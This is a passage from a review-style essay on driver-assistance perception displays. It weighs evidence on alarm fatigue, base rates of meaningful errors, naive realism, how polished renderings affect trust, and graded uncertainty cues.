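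The missing request is like the missing woman in that the driver gets no signal either way. But the researchers trained a model on the recordings to predict how aware of the situation people said they were, on a scale from 0 to 3, every 30 seconds. The predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.78 and were off by 0.71 points on average. People who have not noticed an obstacle have no reason to lower their rating, so a model of these ratings cannot show whether they looked up from the game in time.

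The same weakness affects other measures of awareness. In Jansen and colleagues' study, the 22 people who watched their own videos reported significantly greater situation awareness with the overlay, but the questionnaire partly measures how much information people feel they have received. Woide and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on handing over control in which extra information improved people's subjective ratings but did not significantly improve an objective measure of their awareness. An overlay may well make drivers feel better informed while they overlook a person it has not marked.

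## When visible errors turn into noise

An unfiltered display mostly adds false detections, flicker and changing labels, since a missed pedestrian doesn't appear on the screen at all. Nearly all of these errors are probably harmless. After seeing a few thousand boxes vanish and come back while nothing happens on the road, a driver may stop caring about the next one.

Alarm fatigue is a slower or weaker response to signals after many that did not matter. The cry-wolf effect is narrower: false alarms make people respond late to a true alarm or ignore it. Hospitals have long experience of both. *Veritas-RPM* (2026), which proposes software to filter alerts from remotely monitored patients, summarises earlier research finding that often more than 70% of alerts from monitoring systems call for no action. Staff who get many alerts override more of them, respond later and trust the equipment less.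 They override more than 90% of the alerts from some systems that advise on clinical decisions.

Fatigue is harder to observe with a flickering box than with an alarm. An alarm interrupts people and calls for a particular response, so researchers can measure how often and how quickly people respond. A flickering box makes no sound and requires no response, and the driver can ignore it by looking at the road. A driver who has stopped noticing the flicker therefore behaves much like one who never looked at the screen.

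### Ignoring a signal and distrusting silence

People can lose faith in a warning system's alerts or in its silence. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, defines compliance as the tendency to act when an alert tells you to, and reliance as the tendency to do nothing when there is no alert. False alarms give people a reason to comply less, and misses give them a reason to rely less because silence no longer means that all is well.

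On a car's screen, compliance would mean watching the road more closely when a box flickers, and reliance would mean relaxing while the picture is steady. Showing errors is useful only if drivers keep complying. They do not need to rely on a steady picture, because at Level 2 they should never relax. A driver who learned from flicker to distrust even a steady picture, and watched the road as a result, would be safer. The worst outcome is a driver who no longer reacts to flicker but still relaxes when it stops.

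### One error in 6,000

As an invented example, suppose an unfiltered display shows 6,000 perception errors in 100 hours of driving, or one a minute, and one of them is consequential. The chance that any given error matters is then 1 in 6,000.

Now suppose the carmaker adds a filter that tries to show only the errors that matter. It keeps 90% of consequential errors and only 1% of harmless ones, which sounds excellent. The share of displayed errors that matter is

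share that matter = (h × C) / (h × C + f × H)

where C and H are the numbers of consequential and harmless errors, h is the share of consequential errors that the filter keeps, and f is the share of harmless errors that it lets through. Here h × C is 0.9 and f × H is 0.01 × 5,999, or about 60. The screen shows about 61 errors in 100 hours, and about 1 in 68 of them matters. Someone who drives five hours a week would see three errors a week, and one that mattered about every five months.

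| Consequential errors kept | Harmless errors kept | Errors shown in 100 hours | Share that matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no filter) | 100% | 6,000 | 1 in 6,000 |
| 90% | 1% | 61 | 1 in 68 |
| 100% | 1% | 61 | 1 in 61 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 7 | 1 in 8 |
| 90% | 0.015% | 2 | 1 in 2 |

Even a filter that catches every consequential error barely helps, because the harmless errors it lets through still far outnumber them. For half of the displayed errors to matter, the filter must let through equal numbers of both. That means letting through only 0.015% of harmless errors, or about one in 6,700 (f = h × C / H).

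The result also depends on how many of the car's errors are consequential. If ten of the 6,000 were, the original filter would do much better, and about 1 in 8 of the errors it showed would matter. So as the automation improves and consequential errors become rarer, it gets harder to build an error display worth a driver's attention.

Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) made the same argument about collision alarms in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*. Because collisions are so rare, even a sensitive system with a low false-alarm rate will give mostly false warnings. They illustrate this with a calculation, which shows how often alarms will be false but not how drivers will react to them.

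Real filters are much less accurate than the invented one. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) includes an alarm designed to predict when a driver is about to disengage the automation. With its threshold set for few false alarms, it went off in 2.3% of the stretches of driving without a disengagement (29 of 1,268) and caught 33% of the disengagements (102 of 308). Only 20% of disengagements got a warning at least one second ahead. A looser threshold caught 57%, but the alarm then went off in 10% of the stretches without a disengagement. A filter that sorted visible errors as well as the stricter setting would show the driver about 138 errors in 100 hours, and only 1 in 415 of those would matter. This is only a rough guide to what is feasible, because predicting a disengagement is a different task from judging a perception error.

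Percentages can also mislead readers about how often errors appear. *Evidence of Absence* (2026) describes a system that listens for hazards hidden from the camera. When its developers limited false alarms to 1% of time windows, it still produced 58 an hour, because an hour contains so many windows. That rate comes from six alarms in about six minutes of hazard-free recording, so the true rate could be quite different. But 58 an hour is roughly a hundred times the rate at which the invented filter shows harmless errors, although both let through "1%".

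It can still be rational to respond to an error that has a 1 in 68 chance of mattering. If the response is two seconds of closer attention to the road, 61 responses take about two minutes in 100 hours, and a supervising driver should be paying that attention anyway. Braking hard 61 times would be harder to justify. The arithmetic shows how little each error is worth, but experiments are needed to learn how drivers respond.

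### False alarms against misses

*On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested whether false alarms do more damage than misses. In the experiment, 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They pressed a key when the gauge left its safe range, which happened in 40 of the 80 half-minute trials. One group worked without help, and the other three had an aid that alerted them when it detected a failure. One aid was perfect. The other two were right in 60% of trials, but one made only false alarms and the other only misses. The students knew in advance which kind of error to expect.

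| Aid | True alarms | False alarms | Missed failures | Response time, all trials | Response time after a true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.82 s | – |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 s | 0.41 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.91 s | 1.69 s |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.88 s | 0.37 s |

After a true alarm, students with the false-alarm-prone aid took about four times as long to respond as those with the perfect aid. They also told real failures from false ones less accurately than students who had no aid. But they still agreed with 93% of the true alarms, so they had not learned to ignore the aid. They seem to have checked the gauge before believing the alarm. Students with the miss-prone aid responded to its rare alarms as fast as those with the perfect aid.

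False alarms reduced reliance as well as compliance. The false-alarm-prone aid never missed a failure, so the students could safely have given the joystick their full attention whenever it was silent. But they steered much worse than the students with the perfect aid, presumably because they kept checking the gauge. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, describes an earlier eye-tracking experiment in which pilots flew a simulated drone with similar aids. According to Dixon and colleagues, frequent false alarms drew the pilots' eyes to the instruments and away from their other work.

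Each group had only about eight students. The false-alarm group also heard 72 alarms to the miss group's 8, so the interruptions alone could explain some of the damage, as Dixon and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that false alarms spoil trust in the whole system because people notice them immediately, whereas a miss can pass unnoticed. In their view, designers shouldn't assume that people notice information because it has serious consequences, since they may notice it only because it stands out. On an unfiltered display, the van's changing label would stand out more than the woman's absence.

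Part of this result could be good news for a supervising driver. In the experiment, looking at the gauge took attention from the other task. In a car, the equivalent of the gauge is the road, so if distrust makes drivers check the road more often, they are doing what Level 2 requires. The harm would come from drivers who stare at the screen to check the flickering box.

### Alarms that make sense to the driver

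Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, divided the alarms that engineers usually call false into two kinds. An unnecessary alarm sounds when the system classifies a situation as dangerous but the driver doesn't think it is, such as when an oversized vehicle drifts into the driver's lane and moves back. The driver doesn't need the alarm but can see what set it off. A false alarm, in their narrower sense, seems to the driver to have no cause.

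Sixty-four people aged 20 to 35 drove through a town in a simulator for 27 minutes. They all met the same 17 events, 12 of them routine and 5 that called for braking or swerving. A quarter of the drivers had no warning system, and a quarter had one that sounded only at the 5 serious events. The other two groups heard 17 alarms, of which 5 were correct. For one group, the other 12 alarms sounded at the routine events. For the other, they sounded about 100 metres before or after those events, so they seemed random. Half of the drivers in each group also had to search for phrases on a touchscreen.

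Drivers braked after 82% of the unnecessary alarms and 35% of the false ones. Some of that difference is to be expected, because a vehicle in your lane is a reason to slow down even without an alarm. Drivers' later behaviour is better evidence of how the alarms affected them. At four of the serious events, where all three systems gave a correct warning, drivers who had heard unnecessary alarms braked more often than any other group, including those with the accurate system. Drivers who had heard false alarms braked less and swerved more, much like drivers with no warning system. They rated their trust in their system at 2.5 on a 5-point scale, compared with 3.3 for the accurate system and 3.8 for the one with unnecessary alarms.

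So two systems with the same 29% accuracy had opposite effects, depending on whether drivers could see the reason for the alarms. Still, among drivers busy with the touchscreen, those with any of the three systems, including the one that gave false alarms, released the accelerator sooner than those with none. At the last and most sudden event, when a parked car pulled out, the groups did not differ significantly, and crashes were rare in all of them. Lees and Lee expect that unnecessary alarms would annoy people over a longer period.

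An unfiltered display would show both errors that drivers can explain and errors that they can't. Someone driving into low sun can guess why the boxes are flickering, and most people would understand why a recycling bin was marked "person" at dusk. But nothing on the road explains why a cyclist's box vanishes in good light. Neural networks often fail for reasons that people can't see, so many of the errors would probably be the unexplained kind, which made drivers in the simulator lose trust in the system.

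Lees and Lee also describe research by Madhavan and co-workers on "easy errors". When an aid misses something that a person spots without effort, the person trusts and relies on it less, even if it does better than the person on hard cases. Confusing a van with a bus is an easy error, so drivers who see it may underrate the car's perception and have another reason to stop looking at the picture.

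### Where the cry-wolf effect failed to appear

Air traffic controllers get an alert when two aircraft are on course to come too close. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) analysed radar data from around 495 such alerts to see whether false ones made controllers slow or careless. Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, with rates ranging from 28% to 58%. Centres with more false alerts also had more alerts that nobody responded to, but there was no evidence that those were true alerts or that controllers there responded later. A conference version, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), covers 497 alerts from five facilities and reaches the same conclusion.

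The controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert went off. They were already watching the traffic, so they usually knew about the problem before the alert, and a false one was easy to recognise. A comparison of five facilities could miss a modest effect, but the result comes from professionals doing their real jobs, which few laboratory experiments can match.

Supervising drivers who watch the road are in a similar position, and a false box on the screen won't necessarily make them slower to brake for a pedestrian they can see. The air traffic study is less reassuring about drivers who aren't paying attention.

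How a signal looks or sounds can affect whether people heed it. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024), a study of West African upper airspace, recorded 315 conflict alerts over 11 months, or about one a day. It raises the possibility of a cry-wolf effect, in which controllers disregard all alarms because false ones are frequent and sound the same as the rest. A flickering box on a car's screen has this problem too, since it looks the same whether or not the error matters.

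Results from driving are mixed. *Alarm mistrust in automobiles* (Bliss and Acton, 2003) tested collision alarms of varying reliability in a simulator, with 70 people in the first experiment. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites this work as evidence that drivers comply less with systems prone to false alarms, but also lists simulator studies in which compliance hardly changed with the false-alarm rate. In one of those, drivers who got false alarms did better than drivers with perfect alarms, because they had stopped depending on the system and were less affected when it missed something. The second experiment in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* used road-hazard sounds with both false alarms and misses, and people ignored the sounds whether their reliability was high or low.

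### Drivers with current assistance systems

Two recent studies suggest that events on the road affect drivers more than the system's state does. *Silence Is Not Assurance* (2026) examined production lane-keeping systems from Toyota, Hyundai and Honda, which report whether they have detected the lane. Drivers made a firm steering input within three seconds of a "not detected" report 1.65 times as often as after a "detected" report. They also did so after 27% of "silent" seconds, when the status was "detected" but the system's confidence was low, compared with 6% of seconds when both status and confidence indicated that the lane was detected.

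The difference disappeared once the analysis allowed for how sharply the planned path turned. The ratio fell to 0.83 after "not detected" reports and 0.89 after silent seconds, and neither differed significantly from 1. Drivers were steering because of the road, whatever the status was, so the difference isn't evidence that they sensed the system's trouble, including trouble the status didn't show. We can't tell from the steering data whether they saw the status and ignored it or never looked, but either way a quiet change of status had no measurable effect on their steering. A flickering box is more noticeable than a change of status, though its meaning is less clear.

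*How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) studied how drivers respond to a failure they can't overlook. People took three simulated drives in a Level 3 car, the first with low risk, the second with high risk and the third with an automation failure either early or late. When the risk was higher, they trusted the car less, monitored it more and took over more often, as they should. When the automation failed, trust dropped immediately but recovered fully. Monitoring rose as the failure began and fell straight away.

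If attention fades so quickly after the automation itself fails, one meaningful on-screen error every few months is unlikely to keep a driver interested in all the others. Drivers weren't necessarily wrong to trust the car again, however, because a car that fails once and then works well deserves some renewed trust. Level 3 users also have less reason than Level 2 drivers to keep watching.

### From alarms to a flickering picture

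The finding most likely to carry over is that people judge a signal by their experience of it, particularly by whether they can tell what caused it. Drivers can do that with a picture as well as with a sound. The base-rate argument also carries over because it is arithmetic, and the numbers are much worse for a picture. Lees and Lee report a field test in which 66 drivers covered 49,000 miles with a collision warning system that gave one warning per 100 miles, a little under half of them false. At an average of 30 mph, 100 hours of driving would produce about 30 warnings, compared with 6,000 visible errors in the invented example. In the experiments on false alarms, between 29% and 56% of alarms were true. Nobody has tested how people respond to a signal that matters once in thousands of times, but it would be surprising if they paid it more attention.

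Visible errors probably cause less annoyance and fewer mistaken reactions than false alarms, because an alarm interrupts the driver, while a flicker doesn't affect someone who isn't looking at the screen. For the same reason, drivers are likely to start ignoring flickers sooner, or never notice them. In *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts*, drivers moved over for an approaching emergency vehicle more quickly after an audible alert than after a visual one, and that visual alert was an explicit message about a single event, which a flicker is not.

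The comparison with alarms doesn't hold if drivers read the flicker as a whole. An alarm is a single event that is either true or false, whereas flicker is more like engine noise, which drivers may notice when it changes without analysing each knock. More flicker can warn of bad conditions even if every error is harmless, as in the smeared-lens example, and the 1-in-6,000 figure is not evidence against this use. Drivers would need to know what is normal for their car and still notice changes after they have stopped noticing single errors. People do this with engine noise, but they hear an engine without trying, and they would have to look at the screen.

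### Days of exposure instead of weeks

No published experiment seems to have measured fatigue from displayed detection errors over weeks. The closest is the three-day study by Jansen and colleagues, in which participants complained about flicker while trust rose. It recorded what people thought of the overlay and the car, but not where they looked or how they reacted to errors. On the second morning, one participant still found the indicators distracting but was "getting a bit more familiar" with them. The participant may have been starting to ignore the indicators or learning to read them.

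Jansen and colleagues recognise that slower changes may take weeks or months to appear. They defend the three days by citing a review of 96 studies of drivers and vehicles, in which researchers called as few as two sessions "long-term". That convention may suit studies of first impressions, but fatigue develops through repetition, and six eight-minute videos add up to less than an hour. The alarm experiments were shorter still, with 40 minutes of main trials in Dixon and colleagues' study and a 27-minute drive in Lees and Lee's. The air traffic controllers had far more experience, but with alerts rather than errors in a picture.

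Most drivers would probably stop noticing individual flickers within a few weeks, especially on a familiar route where the flickers had never led to a problem. Whether they would still notice a sudden increase is much less certain. Counting glances at the screen wouldn't fully answer this, because a driver who looks at the flicker less in the eighth week may have started ignoring it or may have learned from it.

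## Does a polished rendering make the car seem more competent?

Drivers may form an impression of the car from its screen even after they stop noticing flicker, and critics of smoothed renderings worry that a tidy picture makes that impression too good. Their worry combines three claims: people like polished pictures, they trust a car more when its picture is polished, and they then watch the road less. Liking the picture does no harm by itself. In the earlier dusk example, the driver overlooked 50 of 1,000 pedestrians, and the software also missed 5 of those 50. If a polished picture led the driver to look away more and overlook 100, the number missed by both would double to 10. If the driver liked the picture but watched the road as closely as before, the number would stay at 5.

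Liza Dixon, a researcher on driving automation, coined the word "autonowashing" for marketing that makes a car sound more autonomous than it is. A lifelike display might give the same impression without words, but no published driving experiment seems to have tested this by varying how realistic a perception display looks while keeping its accuracy fixed. The indirect evidence comes from military displays, a driving study that varied the look of a different screen, and overlays that differed in style or content.

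### Why people choose realistic displays

In *Naive Realism*, Smallman and St. John (2005) reviewed studies of tactical displays that they and their colleagues had done for the US Navy. Users repeatedly preferred realistic displays and expected to do better with them, but did worse. Smallman and St. John call this naive realism (unlike the philosophical theory of the same name), and define it as "misplaced faith in people's ability to extract information from realistic displays". They trace it to how seeing feels in everyday life. It seems easy, accurate and complete, but they argue that it is none of these.

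Seeing feels easy, so people assume that a picture resembling the world will take no effort to interpret. Navy users were enthusiastic about miniature 3D ships and aircraft, but in tests of naming, memory and visual search, people identified plain military symbols more reliably. Many aircraft look alike, so realistic drawings do too, whereas a designer can make each symbol distinct.

Judging distances in a picture is one case where seeing is less accurate than it feels. In a perspective view, a lane looks half as wide at twice the distance, but a short stretch of road takes up only about a quarter of the height. People tend to assume that both halve. Suppose a picture from a raised viewpoint shows a pedestrian one metre behind a parked car. If the pair were 40 metres away instead of 20, a viewer who made this assumption would take the gap for about half a metre. Smallman and his colleagues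 found this error in 71% of the line drawings they collected from a large group of psychology students. The error probably matters little in a car, because no driver needs to measure gaps on the screen, and people also misjudge distances on the real road.

The belief that people take in everything in front of them matters more. Smallman and St. John describe a well-known experiment in which a man stopped pedestrians to ask for directions. While two people carried a door between him and the pedestrian, a different man took his place, and most of the pedestrians did not notice. In the Navy studies, people watching a busy display sometimes did little better than guess when asked about changes, yet they were confident they could spot them. A plain table of the important changes shortened response times by up to 80% and eliminated misses. An instant replay, which many participants and colleagues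 had expected to help, was worse than no aid.

Drivers who feel sure they would notice a person missing from the screen are probably making the same mistake. They would make it with any display, although a lifelike one may encourage it.

Smallman and Maia Cook later tested the theory directly in *Naïve Realism* (2011). In two experiments, people laid out or judged concealed routes across realistic terrain, using displays with different amounts of detail. They generally expected to do better with more realism than the task required. A less detailed display could make the task easier because it brought out the overall shape of the land. People with good spatial ability corrected their expectations just by doing the task, but those with poor spatial ability needed explicit feedback on their performance.

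Drivers get very little feedback of that kind, because so many misses are harmless. If Smallman and Cook are right about the role of feedback, a driver could go on overrating a lifelike display for years.

These studies support the first claim, that people like realism, and show that liking a display is a poor guide to how well it works. They don't show that realism makes people overrate the machine behind the display. Naive realism is misplaced faith in one's own perception, so someone can wrongly believe that a 3D scene is easy to read and still have sensible doubts about the sensors that supplied it. The Navy users also had to work from the display, whereas a driver can see the road through the windscreen.

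One mistake could plausibly lead to the other, though. Smallman and St. John suggest that some users want realism as a safeguard against designers who might leave out something they need. Those users might assume that a lifelike picture is complete. On a screen of grey shapes, a blank pavement could mean that the pavement is empty or that the screen doesn't draw what is there. On a screen that looks like drone footage, with trees, shop fronts and street signs, a blank pavement looks like film of an empty one. Tesla's Reality View is generated video, so a blank pavement on it doesn't guarantee that the real one is empty, but a driver may well respond to it as if it were film. Nobody has tested whether drivers interpret a blank pavement differently on the two kinds of screen.

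### Does a better-looking screen raise trust?

In *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001), Michelle Yeh and Christopher Wickens had 16 military personnel pilot an unmanned aircraft and search for camouflaged targets in terrain drawn at two levels of realism. Cues pointed to some of the targets and were accurate either 100% or 75% of the time. When the cues were reliable, more realistic terrain made people rely on them more.

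Greater reliance does not necessarily mean greater trust. In *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention*, which appears to describe the same experiment, Yeh and Wickens (2000) report that realism did not directly influence trust in the display. In her doctoral dissertation, *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, Yeh (2000) attributes the effects of realism to the targets being harder to see in the more detailed scene. People who struggle to find a target have a good reason to use a cue, regardless of what they think of the system.

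Lee and See probably had this experiment in mind when they linked realistic images to greater trust and reliance. By Yeh's own account, the evidence supports only the link to reliance. Her explanation also doesn't carry over well to cars, because extra detail on the screen might make a drawn pedestrian harder to find, but it does not hide the real one from a driver looking through the windscreen. With 16 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect on trust.

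*The DAUX Framework* (Frison, 2020), a doctoral thesis on how people experience automated cars, reports a driving experiment that found an effect of appearance, though on a screen unrelated to perception. In a Level 2 simulator, 48 students aged 19 to 26 travelled along a motorway at 120 km/h, coming up behind 12 slower vehicles on each drive. The car detected all 12 and slowed down for half of the students, but failed to detect 3 for the other half, who had to brake themselves.

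Each student took four drives, each with a different version of an infotainment screen that controlled the phone, music and air conditioning. The screen was either attractive or ugly, and its buttons either worked normally or needed two to eight presses to respond. Frison then asked the students to rate the vehicle as a whole, scoring trust and distrust separately on seven-point scales.

The car's missing 3 of 12 vehicles had by far the largest effect on trust and distrust. Trust averaged 2.55 in the unreliable car and 3.91 in the reliable one, while distrust averaged 3.56 in the unreliable car and 2.34 in the reliable one. Faulty buttons lowered trust from 3.40 to 3.06 and raised distrust from 2.80 to 3.10. The look of the screen had no significant effect on trust, but distrust was lower with the attractive screen (2.81) than with the ugly one (3.09). The students also felt slightly more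 secure with the attractive screen.

A prettier menu for music and air conditioning made people a little less suspicious of a car that drove the same. Similarly, the Ulm group found that a cluttered overlay lowered people's ratings of the car's abilities. Frison concludes that a screen's usability and appearance wrongly affect drivers' sense of security, and recommends that a Level 2 car always make its current performance clear.

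However, appearance affected distrust less than a quarter as much as the missed vehicles did. Frison also told the students that they would try four different types of automated vehicle and asked them to judge each as a single system, which encourages people to count an ugly menu against the whole car. But a perception display is about the car's driving, so its appearance may affect judgements of the automation more than a music menu's does.

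Colley, Jansen and colleagues (2026) study the perception display more directly in *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations*. They recruited 74 people in the United States for an online study over three days, in which participants rode in a simulated Level 4 car with an overlay on the windscreen. An optimisation program could alter 16 features of the overlay, such as whether it coloured road users or drew the planned path, and how large or transparent each element was.

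The program searched for the settings that each person rated best for trust, perceived safety, visual appeal and other qualities, while keeping mental workload low. On the first day, most participants rated one or more versions of the overlay and ended up with a final design chosen by an expert panel, the participants themselves or the program. Over the next two days, the program continued adjusting the overlay for some participants, while the others kept their first-day design. Another group saw no overlay.

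Among people whose overlay kept adapting, trust rose from 4.3 out of 5 on the first day to 4.7 on the third. Perceived safety, on a scale from −3 to 3, rose from 1.4 to 2.2. Across the three days, they rated the overlay's visual appeal at 5.97 out of 7, compared with 4.83 among people with a frozen design. They also trusted the car significantly more than the frozen-design group did. The simulated car drove and detected pedestrians equally well for both groups.

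This is the clearest sign that adjusting a perception display can raise trust without improving the car. A carmaker could tune its screen towards higher trust ratings in the same way. But the program changed what the overlay showed as well as how it looked, so the change in information may have raised trust more than the change in appearance. The gap in trust between the groups did not grow significantly over the three days, and part of it may have existed on the first day, before the researchers treated the groups differently. People whose overlay kept adapting also felt more strongly that the design was their own, which could lead anyone to give higher ratings.

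Colley and colleagues mention an experiment by Häuslschmid and co-workers in which drawing the car's interpretation of the road as a miniature world could raise trust. A miniature world is close to a smoothed rendering, so the result fits the critics' fear, but it doesn't show whether a rougher drawing of the same information would have raised trust as much.

### Flawless overlays for remote assistants

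A weaker version of the critics' claim is that any clean picture raises trust, realistic or not. In a relevant study, Brandt and colleagues asked 114 people to imagine being a remote assistant for driverless cars and showed them seven animated scenes in which a car had stopped because it could not continue. One group saw plain video, while the others saw vehicles and pedestrians marked with boxes, filled in with colour, or both. The markings contained no errors.

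The researchers expected a more transparent display to improve understanding and make people less trusting and less complacent, because they would learn the system's limits. The questionnaire averages below are on scales from 1 to 5. The group sizes in the published results add up to 109 rather than 114.

| Display | People | Understanding and predictability | Trust | Complacency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
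| Plain video | 25 | 3.13 | 3.23 | 2.82 |
| Boxes | 29 | 3.18 | 3.14 | 2.75 |
| Coloured objects | 30 | 3.17 | 3.20 | 3.14 |
| Boxes and colour | 25 | 3.08 | 3.16 | 3.03 |

Understanding, trust and awareness of the situation did not differ significantly between the displays. Trust did not rise, which is weak evidence against the view that flawless markings automatically make people trust a car more. But the groups were so small that the study would probably have missed a difference in trust of less than about 0.3 points. The expected fall in trust was also very unlikely to appear, because people can't learn where the software fails from markings without errors.

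Complacency, meaning a relaxed attitude to the duty of supervising, differed weakly across the four displays (p = 0.042), but no two displays differed significantly. Brandt and colleagues state in their discussion that complacency was lowest with the coloured objects, but their own figures put it highest there. By those figures, the fuller colouring went with slightly more relaxed attitudes, but the result is too fragile to support critics of polished displays. It also reflects only what people said about supervising, since they had no real car to supervise.

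### Do people watch the road less?

In *Situational Awareness, Driver's Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance* (2019), Petersen, Robert and colleagues at the University of Michigan recorded where people looked. The extra information was spoken, so the study is about helpful information rather than polish. Thirty people sat in a simulator while a car steered and kept its speed on a highway at 70 mph (113 km/h). The car could not steer around a stopped vehicle, so the participants had to take over whenever one blocked their lane. Otherwise, they searched for the letter Q among Os on a touchscreen.

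Participants competed for cash by earning points. They gained one point for each completed search, lost 15 for coming within 76 metres of a stopped vehicle before changing lanes, and lost 25 for a collision or emergency braking. Each person completed three drives of about ten minutes. On one, the car gave no messages. On another, it announced "Stopped vehicle ahead" about five seconds before reaching the vehicle. On the third, it made the announcement slightly earlier and then told the driver either that no action was needed or to take control.

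| Message | Trust score | Share of time looking at the road | Distance from stopped vehicle when changing lanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8 | 18% | 97 m |
| Announcement | 30.6 | 12% | 130 m |
| Announcement and instruction | 31.3 | 12.5% | 85 m |

Both kinds of message raised trust and cut the time drivers spent looking at the road by about a third, from roughly 108 seconds in a ten-minute drive to between 72 and 75. Drivers who received instructions also came much closer to the stopped vehicle before leaving the lane than drivers who received only the announcement, although neither group differed significantly on this measure from drivers who received no messages.

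Petersen and colleagues count this as a success, because they wanted people to trust the car enough to concentrate on something else. For a supervising driver on a real road, it would be a concern. The participants' behavior was reasonable, since the messages were always right and looking at the touchscreen earned money. When messages are accurate, drivers know when to look up and can look away in between with little risk. The study did not include a drive on which the car failed to announce a stopped vehicle, when the habit of looking away would have mattered most.

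A smoothed rendering may work in a similar way, since it seldom looks wrong and a driver may come to trust it. But a picture doesn't alert the driver to a hazard as a spoken message does, so its effect on how closely the driver watches the road could be smaller, or it could be worse if the driver looks at the screen instead.

In the Munich simulator study, the drivers who trusted the car more also took over sooner. Frison's ratings and those of the 2026 overlay study therefore can't show that drivers with a polished picture would supervise less well.

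Yeh and Wickens's experiment measured what people noticed. The cues helped them find the targets they expected but drew their attention away from unexpected ones. When the cues were right only 75% of the time, people noticed more of the unexpected targets that appeared alongside a cued object, but benefited less from the cues. Knowing the cues were unreliable seems to have kept them looking around. If drivers respond the same way, a display with visible errors might help them notice a pedestrian the software has missed, while a display that always looks right might narrow their attention to what it shows.

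That is the best experimental support for the critics' third claim, but the effect depends on wrong cues, not on a plain-looking scene. One cue in four was wrong in the experiment, far more often than a consequential error occurs on the road. A polished screen hides errors, so it could have the same effect as a reliable cue, whether it shows photorealistic drawings or grey blocks.

Tesla replaced simple shapes with Reality View in the same update that brought a new version of the driving software, so the change doesn't isolate the effect of realism. Owners who start to watch the road less may be responding to smoother driving as much as to the picture. Interviews with owners would have the same problem, since few people can say which of two simultaneous changes made them relax.

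### A clean picture may simply be easier to read

Defenders of smoothing can reply that people may prefer a clean picture because it works better. At 50 km/h, a driver who understands the picture half a second sooner can watch the road for about 7 metres more. In that case, a rise in trust could be a sensible response to a useful display, and roughening the picture to prevent overtrust would make it less useful.

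Naive realism supports part of this reply. To counter the belief that seeing is easy, Smallman and St. John advise designers to "simplify and caricature reality", which means removing whatever hinders recognition while keeping the object familiar. They report that caricatured icons, which combined features of realistic drawings and military symbols, did extremely well on both performance and preference. A car's screen with plain grey vehicles, clear figures and no trees follows that advice better than drone-style video, and probably better than a street full of flickering boxes.

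So the theory distinguishes clean pictures from lifelike ones, which critics of polished displays tend to treat as the same. The evidence that realism hurts performance counts only against lifelike pictures. Tesla's older display of simple shapes was closer to a caricature than Reality View is. If drivers take in Reality View more slowly, the generated trees and buildings are a more likely cause than the removal of flicker.

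The evidence that drivers find clean pictures easier comes mostly from their own ratings. In the 2026 study, people whose overlay kept adapting rated their mental workload at 7.3 on a scale of 1 to 20 at first and 4.4 by the end, though most of the drop came between the first day and the second, when they were also getting used to the task. Smallman and St. John found that people are poor judges of which displays help them, so a driver's feeling that a picture is easy to read isn't good evidence that it is. To find out, researchers would have to measure how quickly and accurately people answer questions about the scene, and how long they look down at the screen to do so.

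An easy-to-read display also has to support the right task. Smallman and St. John want displays to keep the features that matter for the task and drop the rest. A caricature drawn for a supervising driver would leave out trees and harmless label changes but exaggerate any signs that detection is getting worse.

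## Showing doubt by degrees instead of every error

A graded uncertainty display can show that detection is getting worse without showing every flicker. It keeps the steady, tracked picture and adds a measure of the system's confidence, such as a colour, a bar, a number or a vibration in the seat. In the dusk scene, the screen keeps showing the van as a van and the cyclist doesn't vanish, while a strip of light on the dashboard turns from blue to red as daylight fades.

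Supporters of smoothing are right that a driver can't interpret every flicker, but flicker does contain information about how well detection is working, as supporters of unfiltered displays argue. Software can count the dropped detections and show the driver the level of doubt as one slowly changing signal, which is easier to read than a street full of boxes. A designer can even show that signal only when doubt might change what the car does.

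A display of doubt can show only the doubt that the software registers, so a pedestrian the detector misses entirely does not change the reading. Kunze notes that automated systems may not detect when they are performing incorrectly, which researchers call silent failures. The problem also affects people outside the car. *Uncertainty on Display* (2025) deals with confidence cues that a driverless car gives to pedestrians, but a car that has missed a pedestrian has no confidence score for that person on which to base a cue.

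An uncertainty display could even do harm when it shows no doubt, because a calm reading can relax the driver. Suppose, with invented figures, that the software misses 100 waiting pedestrians at dusk. A driver without the display overlooks 5% of them, so both the driver and the software miss 5 people. With the display, the driver overlooks 2% when it shows doubt and 10% when it doesn't. If the display shows doubt at 80 of the 100 misses, the number missed by both falls to 3.6. If it shows doubt at only 50, the number rises to 6. The display helps only if it shows doubt at 63 or more of the 100 misses. If a calm reading didn't relax the driver, any warning would be a gain.

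### Why one symbol raised trust and a set of bars lowered it

Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, worried that drivers who think the automation is infallible will misuse it. Their display was a stylised face whose gestures signalled when the system was uncertain, but not how uncertain it was. Helldin and co-workers (2013) used abstract bars that could show several levels of uncertainty. According to Kunze, drivers with the display handled takeovers more safely in both experiments. But Colley and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper that the face raised trust and the bars lowered it.

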